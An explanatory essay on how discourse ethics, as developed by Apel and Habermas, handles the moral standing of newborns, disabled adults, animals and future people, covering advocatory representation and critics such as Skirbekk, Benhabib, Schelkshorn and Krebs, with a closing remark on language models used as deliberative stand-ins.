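# How Discourse Ethics Treats Beings Who Cannot Argue

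## What discourse ethics claims and why it relies on people who can argue

Discourse ethics is a moral theory according to which a norm (a rule such as "keep your promises") is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free argument among equals. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas founded it. Apel set out the basic argument in a 1973 paper, and Habermas, his colleague, developed the better-known version in essays from 1983 on. Both started from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that a person should act only on principles that she could will everyone to follow. They kept Kant's demand for universal agreement but turned his test, which a person can do alone, into a discussion.

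Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) belonged to the second generation of the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists with roots in Marxism. He had two operations for a cleft palate as a small child, and The Irish Times' *Jürgen Habermas, German philosopher and sociologist, dies aged 96* (2026) reports that he remembered struggling to make himself understood. He regarded discourse ethics as joint work with Apel. In *Morality and Ethical Life*, Habermas (1988) wrote that the two of them had begun to rebuild Kant's ethics "by grounding moral norms in communication".

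### Validity claims and practical discourse

Suppose a nurse tells a patient that he must stay in bed tonight. He might reply that getting up would do him no harm, that she has no business giving him such an order, or that she doesn't mean it and only wants a quiet shift. Each reply challenges a different validity claim, Habermas's term for something a speaker implicitly asserts and can be asked to defend. The three claims are that a statement is true, that a norm or command is right, and that the speaker is sincere (see the entry *Jürgen Habermas* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Habermas holds that every utterance makes all three, along with an implicit guarantee that the speaker could support them with reasons, and that the hearer is free to accept or reject them.

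Communicative competence is the ability to make validity claims, to answer them with yes or no, and to give reasons. Most of the theory's trouble with infants and animals starts with its reliance on this ability.

Critics doubt that there are exactly three claims. Andreas Dorschel pointed out that you can also reject an utterance because it is too loud or in bad style. Joseph Heath's objection is more damaging. He suggests that only the claim to truth may belong to the meaning of what people say, since I can fully understand you when you call something wrong even if I don't know how you would justify it. If Heath is right, ordinary talk commits speakers to much less than Habermas thought. But the main argument for discourse ethics doesn't depend heavily on this, because it begins with people who are already arguing, and they have committed themselves to giving reasons whatever their words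 mean.

Most claims go unchallenged. When a hearer rejects one and the disagreement matters, the two sides can fight, bargain or argue. Habermas reserves the word "discourse" for arguing, in which the parties stop relying on the disputed claim, examine it, and try to convince each other by reasons alone. If the dispute is about whether a norm is right, the discussion is a practical discourse.

Bargaining can also end in agreement, but Apel thinks that isn't enough. In an essay on utopia that appeared in English in Benhabib and Dallmayr's *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990), he gives the example of rival mafia gangs, which may agree on terms that let all of them carry on the drug trade undisturbed. Their agreement is rational and perhaps stable, but it harms other people. Practical discourse rules out such a settlement because the objections of affected third parties count as much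 as anyone's.

### The two principles

Two principles state the theory, and they are usually known by their letters. Habermas changed the wording several times, but the versions of 1983 come to this:

(D) A norm can be considered valid only if everyone it affects approves of it, or could approve of it, as a participant in a practical discourse.

(U) A norm is valid only if everyone it affects can accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects for everyone's interests when the norm is generally followed, and can prefer them to those of the known alternatives.

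(D) ties the validity of a norm to agreement, and (U) gives participants the question they use to test a proposed norm. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, distinguishes the approval in (D) from a contract, which each party signs for its own reasons. People who approve a norm in a practical discourse do so for reasons they all find convincing.

Habermas first argued for (U) and derived (D) from it. In the early 1990s he reversed this order, starting from (D), which he widened to cover legal as well as moral norms, and treating (U) as its application to morality. He also reworded (D) to require the possible agreement of all affected "persons", a word that matters later in this report.

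What makes an argument a fair one? Habermas borrowed his rules from Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, and offered them as a sample rather than a complete code. In paraphrase:

1. Anyone competent to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express his or her attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, from outside or within, to stop a speaker from exercising these rights.

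No hospital ethics committee or parliament has ever fully met these conditions, but Habermas holds that people who argue presuppose them anyway. If a chairman announced that his committee had convinced itself by argument, and then mentioned that he had sent the doubters home beforehand, anyone could see without a moral theory that "convinced" was the wrong word.

### From arguing to equality

The whole theory depends on the idea behind that example, the performative contradiction, which is a conflict between what a speaker says and what she has to presuppose in order to say it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." By saying that it is raining, the speaker claims to be sincere, but she then says she doesn't believe it. Apel applies the idea to equality with roughly the following argument.

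Anyone who sincerely asserts something claims that it holds for everybody and that good reasons could bring others to agree. She thereby opens her claim to objections, which must be judged by their reasons, whoever raises them. So she already treats everyone who might object as an equal in the argument. If she then asserts that she has no obligation to recognise the others as having equal rights, she is asking them to agree on the merits while denying them the standing that would make their agreement worth having. A sceptic can't escape this by demanding a proof of equality, since demanding reasons is itself part of arguing.

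These equals include more than the people present. Apel distinguishes the real communication community, the people who actually argue with one another, from an ideal one, the unlimited community of equal arguers whose agreement a true or right claim would deserve. Anyone who argues addresses the first and has to presuppose the second. Apel concluded from this that the community must concern itself with all human needs, as potential claims, so far as argument can reconcile them with the needs of everyone else. Kettner quotes this basic norm in *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*.

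Habermas takes a slightly different route to (U). Arguers presuppose that nobody who could contribute is excluded, that all have an equal chance to speak, that they mean what they say, and that only the better reason moves them. He combines these presuppositions with a modest idea of what it is to justify a norm. Under those conditions, somebody will have a well-founded objection to any reason that favours some people's interests over others', so only norms that everybody can accept with the consequences in view will survive.

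Apel and Habermas disagreed about how much this proves. Apel called it an ultimate grounding that needs no further justification, because no one can deny the principle without a performative contradiction or deduce it from anything else without already assuming it. Habermas thought the test only helps to identify the rules that arguers rely on. He considered his account of those rules fallible and held that no moral norm follows from them directly.

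Apel anticipated the objection that equality in a seminar obliges nobody outside it. He replied that disputed claims of any kind can be justified only through argument, so anyone who wants a justified answer to a practical conflict, and not just a victory or a deal, has already accepted the rules of argument. But someone might still want the victory. Habermas concedes a good deal to the objection. He says that the duty to let others speak in a discussion is a duty of argument and not yet a moral duty, and that morality comes in only when people bring norms of action into the discussion to be tested.

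In a 1988 footnote, Habermas admitted that the derivation of (U) in his original essay had begged the question, because it built the assent of everyone concerned into the notion of a justified norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of his critics and hardly any of his followers (William Rehg is the possible exception) think that the logical derivation succeeds. Habermas came to present (U) as a hypothesis, to be supported by the universal practice of argument and by an account of how modern societies lost their shared religious and traditional foundations. So the secure part of the argument is only that people who argue in good faith treat one another as equals while they argue. Deriving a universal morality from this takes further premises, which are open to dispute.

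Even if the argument fully succeeds, the equality it establishes holds only between beings who can argue. A speaker contradicts herself when she dismisses a possible objector, but it is far from clear that the same is true when she dismisses a creature that could never object.

### Why the discussion has to be real

A thoughtful person could presumably ask herself the question in (U) without calling a meeting. Habermas thinks that she would often get it wrong.

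A hospital ward's rule that visitors leave at eight looks harmless until a patient mentions that his wife finishes work at nine. The staff who wrote the rule may have thought hard about what patients need, but they did so as people who go home at eight themselves. Each person usually knows best how a rule will affect her own life, and others misjudge it, sometimes out of selfishness and very often out of ignorance. Kant, as Habermas reads him, assumed that anyone could imagine himself in anyone else's situation. That is a fair assumption where people have similar lives and beliefs, but where they don't, people who try this mostly attribute their own outlook to others.

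The same complaint applies to other thought experiments. The American philosopher John Rawls asked readers to picture people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own position in society. George Herbert Mead, an earlier American philosopher, asked anyone making a moral judgment to put herself in the place of each person concerned. Habermas keeps Mead's exercise but makes it public, so that everyone does it at once and can correct the others' attempts.

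People can also misdescribe their own needs, and Habermas expects participants to revise what they say about themselves when others give them reason to. A patient who insists that he wants no visitors may realize, when asked why, that he is ashamed of how he looks. But nobody else can give his answer for him. In Habermas's account, each person's yes or no is "nonsubstitutable", partly because it carries information and partly because people who must live under a norm should be able to see themselves as its authors.

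This requirement is less strict than it sounds. (D) requires only that a norm meets or *could* meet with approval, and Apel says that any actual discussion needs limits on time and topic, and even needs some people to represent others. So adults who could speak for themselves often depend on others to speak for them. But an adult can later say that her representative got it wrong. Advocatory representation, which means putting forward the claims of a being who cannot take part at all, lacks that check.

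### Affected, but not a participant

Principle (D) refers both to everyone a norm affects and to the participants in a discourse. As long as the examples are disputes among competent adults, these are the same people, so nobody notices the distinction.

A hospital might propose a norm that lets staff sedate any patient who struggles during a necessary procedure, provided that researchers have first tested the drug on monkeys. The norm affects a woman awaiting surgery, a newborn in intensive care, and a laboratory monkey that receives the trial doses. The woman can ask why the staff don't try holding a patient's hand first. She can also say that losing consciousness frightens her more than pain does, and press for an exception. The newborn has at least as much at stake and can only cry. The monkey is put at risk for the sake of the other two, and it can resist the needle but can't dispute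 the reasons for it.

All three plausibly have interests, so all three seem to fall under the part of (U) about consequences for everyone's interests. Only the woman can accept or refuse those consequences for reasons. If (U) requires actual acceptance from every affected being, it wrongly invalidates every norm that affects a newborn, including the norm that staff must feed it. If "all affected" includes only those who can join the argument, the woman's acceptance may be enough to make a norm valid, and the other two count only as far as she or another speaker happens to care about them. Alexy's rules let her raise the monkey's pain but don't oblige anyone to.

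The remaining option is to ask what the newborn or the monkey *would* accept if it could take part. Somebody else then has to imagine the answer for it, and Habermas distrusted this kind of imagining when Kant relied on it for other adults.

The two groups are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes (D) as covering everyone affected and, in the next sentence, all agents. Habermas's later wording, "affected persons", excludes the monkey without a stated reason and does not change the newborn's position.

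In 1988 Habermas asked how a theory limited to subjects capable of speech and action could respond to the fact that "mute creatures are also vulnerable". He also raised a problem about the dead victims of past injustice, who can't consent to anything, and wondered whether it was obscene for those who profited from their suffering to expect their consent. His paper offered no solution to either problem, and he concluded that moral theory should be modest about what it can do.

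## Who counts: participants, people affected and possible participants

If a man poisons his neighbour's dog, he wrongs the neighbour. Whether he also wrongs the dog depends on whether it has moral standing, meaning that others owe it something for its own sake. A theory can forbid the poisoning without granting the dog any standing. Similarly, discourse ethics could condemn the neglect of newborns simply because adults care about them. Most people want newborns to have standing of their own, and it isn't obvious that discourse ethics can justify this.

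Apel and Habermas never settled on one account of who has standing. Their writings contain at least five, and these give very different results for beings who can't argue.

| Who has standing | A newborn | An adult with a profound lifelong cognitive disability | A laboratory monkey | A person born in 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who can argue now | No | No | No | No |
| Those who could come to argue | Yes | Doubtful | No | Doubtful |
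| Apel's "virtual participants" | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| All whose interests a norm affects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Those who take part in our interactions | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

### Five answers

One answer is that only beings who can argue now have standing. Alexy's first rule, which admits anyone competent to speak and act, points this way, as does Apel's essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr, which imagines replacing technocratic planning with agreement among "all mature acting human subjects". This answer is attractive because a speaker who dismisses beings who can argue contradicts herself, so protecting them requires no further premise. The answer also does not favour humans as such. The Norwegian philosopher Gunnar Skirbekk (2018), in *Gradualizm etyczny* ("Ethical Gradualism"), remarks that it is only an empirical fact that all the participants we know of are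 human. Intelligent Martians who could talk would have a right to join.

If only those who can argue have moral standing, a patient under anaesthetic is a problem, because she can't argue and nobody thinks she has lost her standing. One reply is that she still has the ability to argue and just can't use it. But a newborn doesn't have that ability at all, so on this view hospital staff have no duties to the newborn itself, only to its parents and one another.

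Counting everyone who could come to argue brings the newborn in, but the only textual support for this is the word "could" in (D), which Habermas kept in 1998. The word most naturally covers competent people whom nobody has asked. Extending it to a being that would first have to acquire the ability to argue is a stretch, though perhaps one the theory ought to make. In *Inclusive Universalism as a Normative Principle of Education*, Stojanov (2023) holds that the demand to include children follows from discourse ethics, but that the approach must be enlarged and corrected to meet it. Potential is also a doubtful basis for standing. Skirbekk asks about the potential of every human egg and sperm cell, and adds that all of us are potentially dead, yet no one thinks this gives us the moral status of corpses. Counting potential also does nothing for a person whose disability means that she will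 never argue.

Apel, by contrast, calls all beings capable of linguistic communication virtual participants in discussion in his 1973 paper "The A Priori of the Communication Community and the Foundations of Ethics". This builds on his argument about assertion. A speaker who has ruled out some objectors in advance can't know that her claim would survive every objection, so she can't do without any possible contributor or contribution. Apel concludes that she must recognise all these beings as persons. He kept to this view. The Viennese philosopher Hans Schelkshorn, in *Dialogische Vernunft und die Grundlagen interkultureller Ethik*, quotes him as holding in 1998 that anyone who so much as thinks with a claim to truth has accepted duties towards all possible partners in discourse.

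Counting possible participants protects the villager whom nobody consulted and, on a generous reading, people who don't exist yet, since their objections could be as good as ours. But it protects them because they could object, so it leaves out a being who will never object to anything. Apel's basic norm covers all human needs, so a newborn's hunger could still count as a claim, though somebody else would have to put it into words. The same is true of the needs of a disabled adult who cannot argue. Somebody could put a monkey's hunger into words just as easily, and the norm excludes it only because it is limited to human needs.

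The widest answer gives standing to everyone whose interests a norm affects, and it has the best textual support. Animal Ethics, an organisation that opposes the use of animals as resources, cites Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), which defines those affected as everyone whose interests the general acceptance of a norm will touch. The definition doesn't mention speech, and Animal Ethics takes it to cover every sentient being. Habermas presumably didn't intend this, since (D) requires the approval of those affected "in their capacity as participants", and a monkey can't take part in discourse.

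In *Kommunikation, Sprache und das Inklusionsproblem der Umweltethik*, Konrad Ott (2015) distinguishes having an interest, as a cow has in hay, from something being in a being's interest, as watering is in a plant's. In the looser sense, a lawn has standing. Interests also vary in how much is at stake. *Towards a principle of most-deeply affected* (2022), which is concerned with social inequality, argues that those most deeply affected by a decision and the history behind it should have a stronger claim. Affectedness would then be a matter of degree, unlike a yes or no to a norm. Basing standing on interests also raises a larger problem, already seen with the newborn and the laboratory monkey. If such beings have standing, their acceptance can't be the reason why norms must respect them.

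Finally, standing might depend on taking part in our interactions, which is how Habermas accounts for a responsibility towards animals that resembles moral duty. On this view, a newborn whom somebody feeds and talks to has standing. But a monkey in the forest would have none, and would gain some by being caught for a laboratory. Skirbekk discusses a related view, on which a community gives standing to its members whatever their abilities. Such a community can include a human with severe brain damage and exclude a chimpanzee with greater abilities. As he notes, it can also exclude some humans and call them subhuman. Ott avoids requiring actual contact by asking whether a being *can* communicate with others, of its own species or another. Standing then depends on an ability again, though one that many animals have.

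### Agents, discussants and subjects

In "The Discourse Principle and Those Affected" (1997), Skirbekk separates roles that tend to be confused in the dispute over whether participation or being affected is what counts. According to Animal Ethics' summary, moral agents can act morally, moral discussants can take part in moral argument, and moral subjects can be morally harmed, whether or not they can act morally or argue.

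A competent adult is an agent, a subject and a discussant, so in most disputes the distinction makes no difference. A four-year-old can perhaps be cruel on purpose, which gives her some share in agency, but she can't yet debate a norm. A newborn is only a subject. With this distinction, "all affected" in (D) refers to subjects and "participants" refers to discussants. It is a mistake to assume that only discussants are subjects. A being that can't argue needs an advocate to bring its interests into the discussion, but its inability to argue has no bearing on whether those interests belong there.

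This is a gain, but it doesn't identify the subjects, because "those who can be morally harmed" is just another description of those who have standing. To identify them, we need a property that subjects have and other things lack, and Skirbekk's species-overlap argument makes it hard to find one that all humans and only humans have.

Skirbekk develops the argument at length in his essay on gradualism, which appeared in German in 1995, before the Polish version, according to the University of Bergen's *Gunnar Skirbekk* page. He starts from the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, so two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant property. The main candidates are the capacity for free and rational action, the ability to press claims about one's interests, and self-awareness. Some humans will probably lack whichever property we choose, and for many such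 properties, some animals will have it to a higher degree than those humans do. If we choose self-awareness, we exclude newborns, which Skirbekk thinks opens the way to a defence of painless infanticide. If we choose something basic enough to include humans with severe brain damage, we also include adult chimpanzees.

Defenders of a sharp line can reply that we should judge individuals by their kind. Skirbekk quotes the American philosopher Carl Cohen, who argued in 1986 that humans who can't perform moral functions still belong to the moral community because they are of a kind that can. On this view, an infant with brain damage has a second-order potential, meaning the potential to have the potential for conscious life, which a healthy chimpanzee infant lacks. Skirbekk finds this interesting but points out that the argument has moved from what this infant can become to what its species can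 become. If a species is a set of genes, it is hard to see why a genetic difference should matter morally between two creatures that can do all the same things. If a species is a universal in Plato's sense, existing on a higher level than any individual, the argument will convince people who already believe in universals. He concludes that potential lends some support to a special status for humans, though not unconditionally.

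A blunter reply is that humans are *us*, and we may look after our own. Skirbekk asks which "we" has the right to decide who belongs to us, and how we would have treated the Neanderthals if they had survived. He takes more seriously the argument that a sharp line between humans and other species protects vulnerable humans, and he mentions the Third Reich in this connection, but he considers the argument a reason for caution, not a decisive one.

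We could respond to the overlap consistently either by giving chimpanzees what we now give humans with severe brain damage or by giving those humans what we now give chimpanzees. Skirbekk wants to raise the animals' status, and thinks that gradualism threatens human dignity only if people use it to lower the status of some humans. He admits, though, that looking closely at borderline cases might reduce our regard for some of the humans among them. He concludes that in discourse ethics every moral subject should have a representative, "each according to its moral status", so animals would be represented, but not necessarily equally with humans.

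### Who decides who is affected?

Suppose a hospital committee has to decide whether monkeys count as affected by a norm that permits drug trials on them. It invites anyone who can speak, hears them all out, and concludes that the monkeys don't count. Nobody has broken a rule of argument, but the monkeys had no say in the decision to leave them out, although they had the most reason to object. Now suppose the committee's terms of reference rule out this conclusion by defining whatever can suffer as affected. The monkeys are safer, but the premise that protects them came from whoever wrote the terms of reference, not from what people presuppose when they argue.

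This circle is easier to break for beings who can speak. If a slave tells his owners that slavery is unjust and they answer him with reasons, they are already treating him as a participant. If they refuse to answer, they can't claim that their norm has survived every objection. He doesn't have to wait for them to admit him, because by objecting he shows that he qualifies. History suggests that owners can take a long time to recognize this. Schelkshorn recalls that Hegel regarded the enslavement of Black people as a stage in their education. Schelkshorn adds that human rights have always expanded through the struggles of people whom the prevailing morality had left out, including slaves, women and homosexuals. But those people could struggle and argue, which a newborn or a monkey can't do.

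Ott is less troubled by this. He grants that only people can examine reasons, so the judging is human-centred. But it doesn't follow that only humans matter, and he expects the participants to examine the scope of morality along with everything else. He also suggests a check on their answers. If quite different criteria, such as sentience and the ability to communicate, pick out the same beings, that is some reason to think the result isn't completely wrong. The check is sensible, but the five answers in the table plainly don't pass it.

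Consistency also limits what the committee can conclude. The philosopher Jon Wetlesen starts with ourselves, as clear cases of beings with moral status, and uses relevant similarities to extend that status to all moral agents, then to persons who aren't agents, and then to subjects who aren't persons. Discussants who reason like this can't include humans with severe brain damage and exclude chimpanzees without giving a reason, and the overlap between the species makes a good reason hard to find. But someone still has to judge which similarities are relevant. A committee that considered only similarity in reasoning would also be consistent, as long as it accepted the consequences for newborns.

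Perhaps the best way out is to put the burden of proof on those who would exclude a being. If discussants wrongly count a being as affected, they or others can object later and correct the mistake. If they wrongly leave it out, the being with the strongest complaint can't make it. Discourse ethics already gives reasons to distrust people's judgments about interests that aren't their own, and so to be wary of a verdict that the excluded beings can't challenge. Putting the burden there can do harm, since a hospital that stops its trials on monkeys may have no safe drug for the newborn. It also still requires a moral premise, because the argument will persuade only someone who already thinks that the excluded being *might* have a claim. But that premise is much weaker than "whatever can suffer has standing". Habermas already needed more than the rules of argument to reach (U), so he could hardly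 reject this premise merely because it comes from outside them.

### Benhabib on membership and Schelkshorn on the limits of argument

The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib finds the same circularity in the theory of citizenship. In *The Rights of Others* (2004), she observes that rules of membership affect the people they exclude, who by definition had no part in making them. A discourse theorist then seems forced to say either that no exclusion is justifiable or that existing borders are historical accidents that need no justification. Benhabib rejects both positions and extends the moral conversation, in principle, to all of humanity. She holds that I owe reasons to anyone whose interests my actions affect, or to that person's representatives. Actual lines of membership remain, but people can challenge and redraw them in public argument. She doesn't claim to derive all this from the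 rules of argument alone, and thinks the respect and reciprocity that participants owe one another belong to the moral outlook of modern societies.

This works fairly well for migrants, who can stand at the border and demand a reason. But a newborn or a monkey depends on a competent speaker to challenge its exclusion. Benhabib's best answer is her mention of representatives, because it makes giving reasons on a newborn's behalf an obligation. She then has to say who is entitled to a representative, and her view is that every human is. That is a good moral premise, but it gives a monkey no claim to a representative.

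Schelkshorn thinks the trouble starts with the attempt to derive morality from argument. He calls reducing morality to the norms of discourse the "intellectualistic fallacy". In his version of Kant's case of the murderer at the door, Nazi henchmen ask whether Jews are hiding in my house. If we were only trying to find out the truth together, I would have to tell them. But I must not, because I have a duty to protect innocent people, and that duty isn't a rule of discussion. Likewise, we help people in need for the sake of their welfare, not to reach agreement with them. Schelkshorn concludes that treating someone as a partner in argument does not amount to recognising her as a person who can be hurt in body and mind.

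Schelkshorn concludes that although reason in dialogue obliges us to weigh the arguments of all rational beings, it doesn't settle in advance whom we must recognise as a rational being. Someone can share Rousseau's suspicion that cosmopolitans look for duties far away and neglect the ones nearby without contradicting himself. So people can answer the question of scope only provisionally, by making their moral intuitions plausible to one another. Schelkshorn directs the charge at Habermas as well as Apel, because he agrees that the derivation of (U) takes its moral content from an undefended notion of a justified norm.

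A defender of Habermas can accept much of this. In a passage that Schelkshorn himself quotes, Habermas describes morality as a protective device that compensates for the extreme vulnerability of persons. So he didn't think morality exists for the sake of argument. People bring their injuries and needs to a discussion and use it to test which norms deal with them fairly. The henchmen aren't taking part in a practical discourse, so I don't break its rules by deceiving them. Apel has an answer too, since he added a principle that requires us to secure the survival of humanity as the real communication community. Schelkshorn acknowledges that this brings a duty to preserve life into the theory.

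Schelkshorn's own proposal doesn't settle the scope of morality either. He thinks morality concerns the welfare of human "(and also non-human)" life, as different cultures interpret it, and leaves those cultures to discuss how much the words in brackets cover. But he seems right that the rules of argument can't settle the scope. If morality protects the vulnerable, a newborn has standing because others can hurt it, and its inability to argue only makes it harder for them to learn what it needs. The same reasoning would apply to the monkey, unless there is some reason to protect only vulnerable persons.

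## Advocatory representation: speaking for those who cannot argue

Skirbekk and Benhabib both end up relying on representatives to bring a newborn's interests into a practical discourse. To see what such a representative would do, imagine that a hospital proposes to take blood from newborns for routine tests whenever its laboratory is least busy, which is usually the middle of the night. An advocate for the newborns would go through roughly these steps:

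1. Notice that the norm affects newborns, who can't take part in the discussion.
2. Find out what their interests are by watching them, asking the nurses and reading the medical research.
3. Turn those interests into claims that others can dispute, such as "nobody should wake a newborn for a test that can wait until morning".
4. Defend the claims against objections, and change or drop them when the objections are good.
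5. Accept or refuse the norm on the newborns' behalf.

Suppose the head of the laboratory replies that night tests let doctors begin treatment on their morning round. The advocate then has to weigh a newborn's interest in sleep against its interest in early treatment. She might accept night tests for babies who show signs of illness and refuse them for the rest. An adult patient would weigh these interests herself, and might reasonably reach a different conclusion from the patient in the next bed.

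Most of this resembles a lawyer's work, except that a lawyer leaves the verdict to a judge, and discourse ethics has no judge. Under (D), an advocate who accepts a norm on a newborn's behalf supplies part of the agreement that is supposed to make the norm valid. Most disputes about advocacy concern this agreement given for someone else.

### Habermas and Apel on speaking for the absent

Habermas, in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), a book about why modern capitalist states might lose their citizens' support, gives the critic of society the role of an advocate. He wanted to know how a critic could show that a society's norms serve only some of its members when nobody is protesting; he wasn't thinking of beings who can't argue. Norms that express interests everyone shares would win agreement in a free discussion, but ideology can make norms that rest on power look as if they served everyone too.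 To expose this, the critic asks what the society's members would have agreed on if they had settled their common affairs by discussion, knowing the economic constraints they faced. She simulates a discourse between groups whose interests conflict, even if no open conflict has broken out.

Habermas says such a simulation can lead "only to a hypothetical result". Confirming it directly would take a practical discourse among the people concerned. A critic who attributes a suppressed interest to a group can test the claim indirectly by predicting what the group will fight over and seeing whether it does. Habermas thinks she can't infer people's interests from human nature, because no theory of human drives has made it plausible that people have a fixed set of needs. He also thinks she shouldn't simply adopt the goals of a group she sympathises with, because nobody could then demand that she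 justify her partisanship.

When the represented being can't argue, this hypothesis can never be directly confirmed, but part of it can be tested. An advocate who says that caged chickens want to get out can open the cage and watch. If they leave, she was right about what they want, but it doesn't follow that a norm permitting cages is wrong. Habermas's doubts about fixed needs also matter less here. Newborns' needs for food, warmth and sleep vary much less than adults' needs, so an advocate is less likely to be wrong about them, at least on the basics.

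Apel's theory leads to advocates in a different way, because absent members of his ideal communication community may have objections too. An advocate for an adult who misses the meeting tries to guess an argument that the adult could have made. But in a 1992 essay on the ecological crisis, Apel also described humans as "good advocates of the interests of animals", a phrase Angelika Krebs quotes in a note in *Discourse Ethics and Nature* (1997). An animal has no argument to guess, so its advocate has to construct one from its interests. Apel's basic norm of 1973 doesn't explain why the advocate should do this, because it covers only human needs.

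### Brumlik and representing people who say no

Habermas and Apel wanted advocates for people who were silent or absent. Micha Brumlik, a German theorist of education, considered cases where the represented person is present and objects. Brumlik (1978), in *Zum Verhältnis von Pädagogik und Ethik* ("On the Relation between Education and Ethics"), describes parents who want to stop their children watching violent television series that the children enjoy. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether such series harmed children or helped them work off aggression. In another case, the authorities consider putting a young repeat offender into residential care against his will, partly to save him from a criminal record, although the benefits of such care are very doubtful. In both cases adults claim, on poor evidence, to know a young person's interests better than the young person does.

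Brumlik points out that adults seldom impose a decision in such cases without discussion. Parents usually try to make a child see the point of a ban, and juvenile courts give reasoned warnings before they do anything harsher. He leaves open whether this talk is a cover for power, a way for complex institutions to reduce uncertainty, or part of democratic life. If it is sincere, it gives the represented person some check on his advocate. A child who explains that all his friends watch the series, and that he'll have nothing to talk about at school, may tell his parents something they hadn't considered.

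Brumlik later collected fifteen essays in *Advokatorische Ethik* ("Advocatory Ethics"), published in 1992 and again in 2004, on the claims of minors and the unborn, relations between generations, and the suffering of animals. In *Micha Brumlik* (2005), a review of the new edition, Reichenbach writes that Brumlik was disappointed with discourse ethics because he thought it couldn't even describe the problems of education properly, let alone solve them. Brumlik also found theories based on compassion too narrow. Reichenbach agrees that Kantian theories explain mutual respect well but lack the vocabulary for relations between unequals. He objects that Brumlik then does much of his arguing within the framework he had criticized, though Reichenbach doesn't see a better alternative.

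German writers on special education still use the book. Schreier (2025), in *Stellvertretung und Bildungsgerechtigkeit* ("Representation and Educational Justice"), considers the usual justifications for acting on a pupil's behalf too weak. He proposes starting from the general relationship between educator and child and then adding Brumlik's ethics. This seems to mean that a teacher can speak for a pupil because she is already responsible for him, not because anyone has authorised her. This plausibly explains why parents and teachers may act as advocates, but it doesn't come from the rules of argument, and it gives no advocate to a being for whom nobody is yet responsible.

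### Krebs: the advocate judges alone

Krebs thinks that advocates cannot give animals a place in a discourse, and she uses factory-farmed chickens as her example. When such chickens show fear, stress or pain, they seem to object to the way people keep them, and when they settle down in a farmyard with their young, they seem to consent. Some theorists have tried to build on signals like these. According to Ott, the political theorist John Dryzek proposed in 1990 that advocates put the communication of natural beings into words, so that it could count as an indirect contribution to practical discourses. Ott himself once hoped to interpret animals' cries of pain as a "no", but didn't pursue the idea after harsh criticism from other discourse theorists.

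Krebs replies that this is the wrong kind of no. A chicken in pain wants the pain to stop, but discourse ethics makes the rightness of a norm depend only on whether participants reject it after hearing one another's arguments and taking everyone's interests equally seriously. So an advocate for the chickens can't pass on their dissent, because they have none of the required kind. Instead, the advocate determines by human criteria for suffering that the chickens are suffering, then decides by human moral standards that equal concern for everyone affected forbids factory farming. No chicken takes part in either step. Krebs calls both steps "monological", meaning that a person could do them by thinking alone, and she says that talk of representation disguises this.

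The charge of monologue is serious because discourse ethics favors dialogue on the ground that people usually know their own interests best. This reason doesn't apply to those who can't talk. Chickens, for example, gain nothing when people discuss their interests instead of reflecting on them alone. Krebs concludes that, for animals, discourse ethics has no advantage over utilitarianism or an ethics of compassion. Her other main objection, that animals have no socio-personal integrity to protect, concerns animals and the rest of nature, whereas the charge of monologue applies equally to newborns.

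Krebs also thinks that discourse ethics is poorly suited to accept advocates because of its "horror" of paternalism, by which she means presuming to know what is good or bad for others and basing moral judgments on that. Adults sometimes accept things that are bad for them, either for the good of all or because they don't much mind. The test in discourse ethics is therefore whether people accept a norm, not whether it is good for them. Krebs thinks the same horror explains why discourse ethics replaced Kant's solitary test. So if an advocate argues that cages are bad for chickens, that kind of reason can't settle the matter under the theory.

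Part of this is easy to answer. When paternalism is wrong, it is usually because it overrides a person's own judgment. A court can do that to Brumlik's young offender, but a nurse who feeds a newborn without asking does not override any judgment, because the newborn has none. (U) also explicitly makes the consequences for everyone's interests relevant.

(U) requires that those affected can *accept* the consequences, but an advocate can't accept them for a newborn in the way an adult accepts them for herself. An adult in hospital can be generous and put up with a noisy night because the staff making the noise are saving the man across the corridor. If an advocate gives up a newborn's sleep for the same reason, the newborn hasn't been generous. Somebody has taken something from it, perhaps rightly. So the advocate must either refuse every concession, which we wouldn't tolerate in an adult,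 or make sacrifices that aren't hers to make.

### Whether other people can correct an advocate

The term "monological" fairly describes the advocate's relation to the chickens, but it fits her discussion with other people less well. A vet can tell her that the stillness she took for contentment is a sign of disease. Someone else can show that her proposal would ruin small farms and leave large ones untouched. She may end up understanding what chickens need better than she would have by thinking alone.

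Whether this answers Krebs depends on the role of agreement in morality. In a note, she reports a debate in Frankfurt between Habermas and the philosopher Friedrich Kambartel, who argued that "consensus" is ambiguous. It can mean an act that brings something about, as saying yes in church seals a marriage, or it can mean insight. Kambartel thought morality rests on insight. In his view, people should test their moral judgments against others' criticism because they may be wrong, but others' agreement doesn't make those judgments right. If so, people who criticise one another's claims about chickens can come to judge better, and the chickens may benefit. But if agreement itself makes a norm right, as Krebs understands Habermas, criticism among humans can't replace the agreement that the chickens don't give.

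I think the reply works only on Kambartel's view. On that view, though, open criticism is a good method that a utilitarian could adopt too. Discourse ethics can keep its advocates, but it has to give up the claim that agreement makes norms right, which is much of what set it apart.

Criticism also can't correct mistakes that everyone shares. Animal Ethics warns that everyone who might speak for animals has grown up in a culture that puts humans first. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, cite psychological research on a similar problem, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has applied to deliberation. Discussion tends to push a group further in the direction its members already lean. A panel of advocates who all underestimate what chickens feel could end up more confident and more wrong than any of them was alone.

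Recent experiments with language models illustrate the same problem. Some researchers have proposed that these models should speak for underrepresented or absent groups. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that discussions among models meet the procedural standards of good deliberation, but that the models' patterns of reasoning often don't match those of humans on the same issue. Giving the models different personas in a pilot test didn't make them behave like a human group. The paper's explanation is that the models start without real differences of perspective and don't develop any. Researchers can't make such comparisons for chickens, which can't say how they reason, so a model that misrepresented them would be harder to detect.

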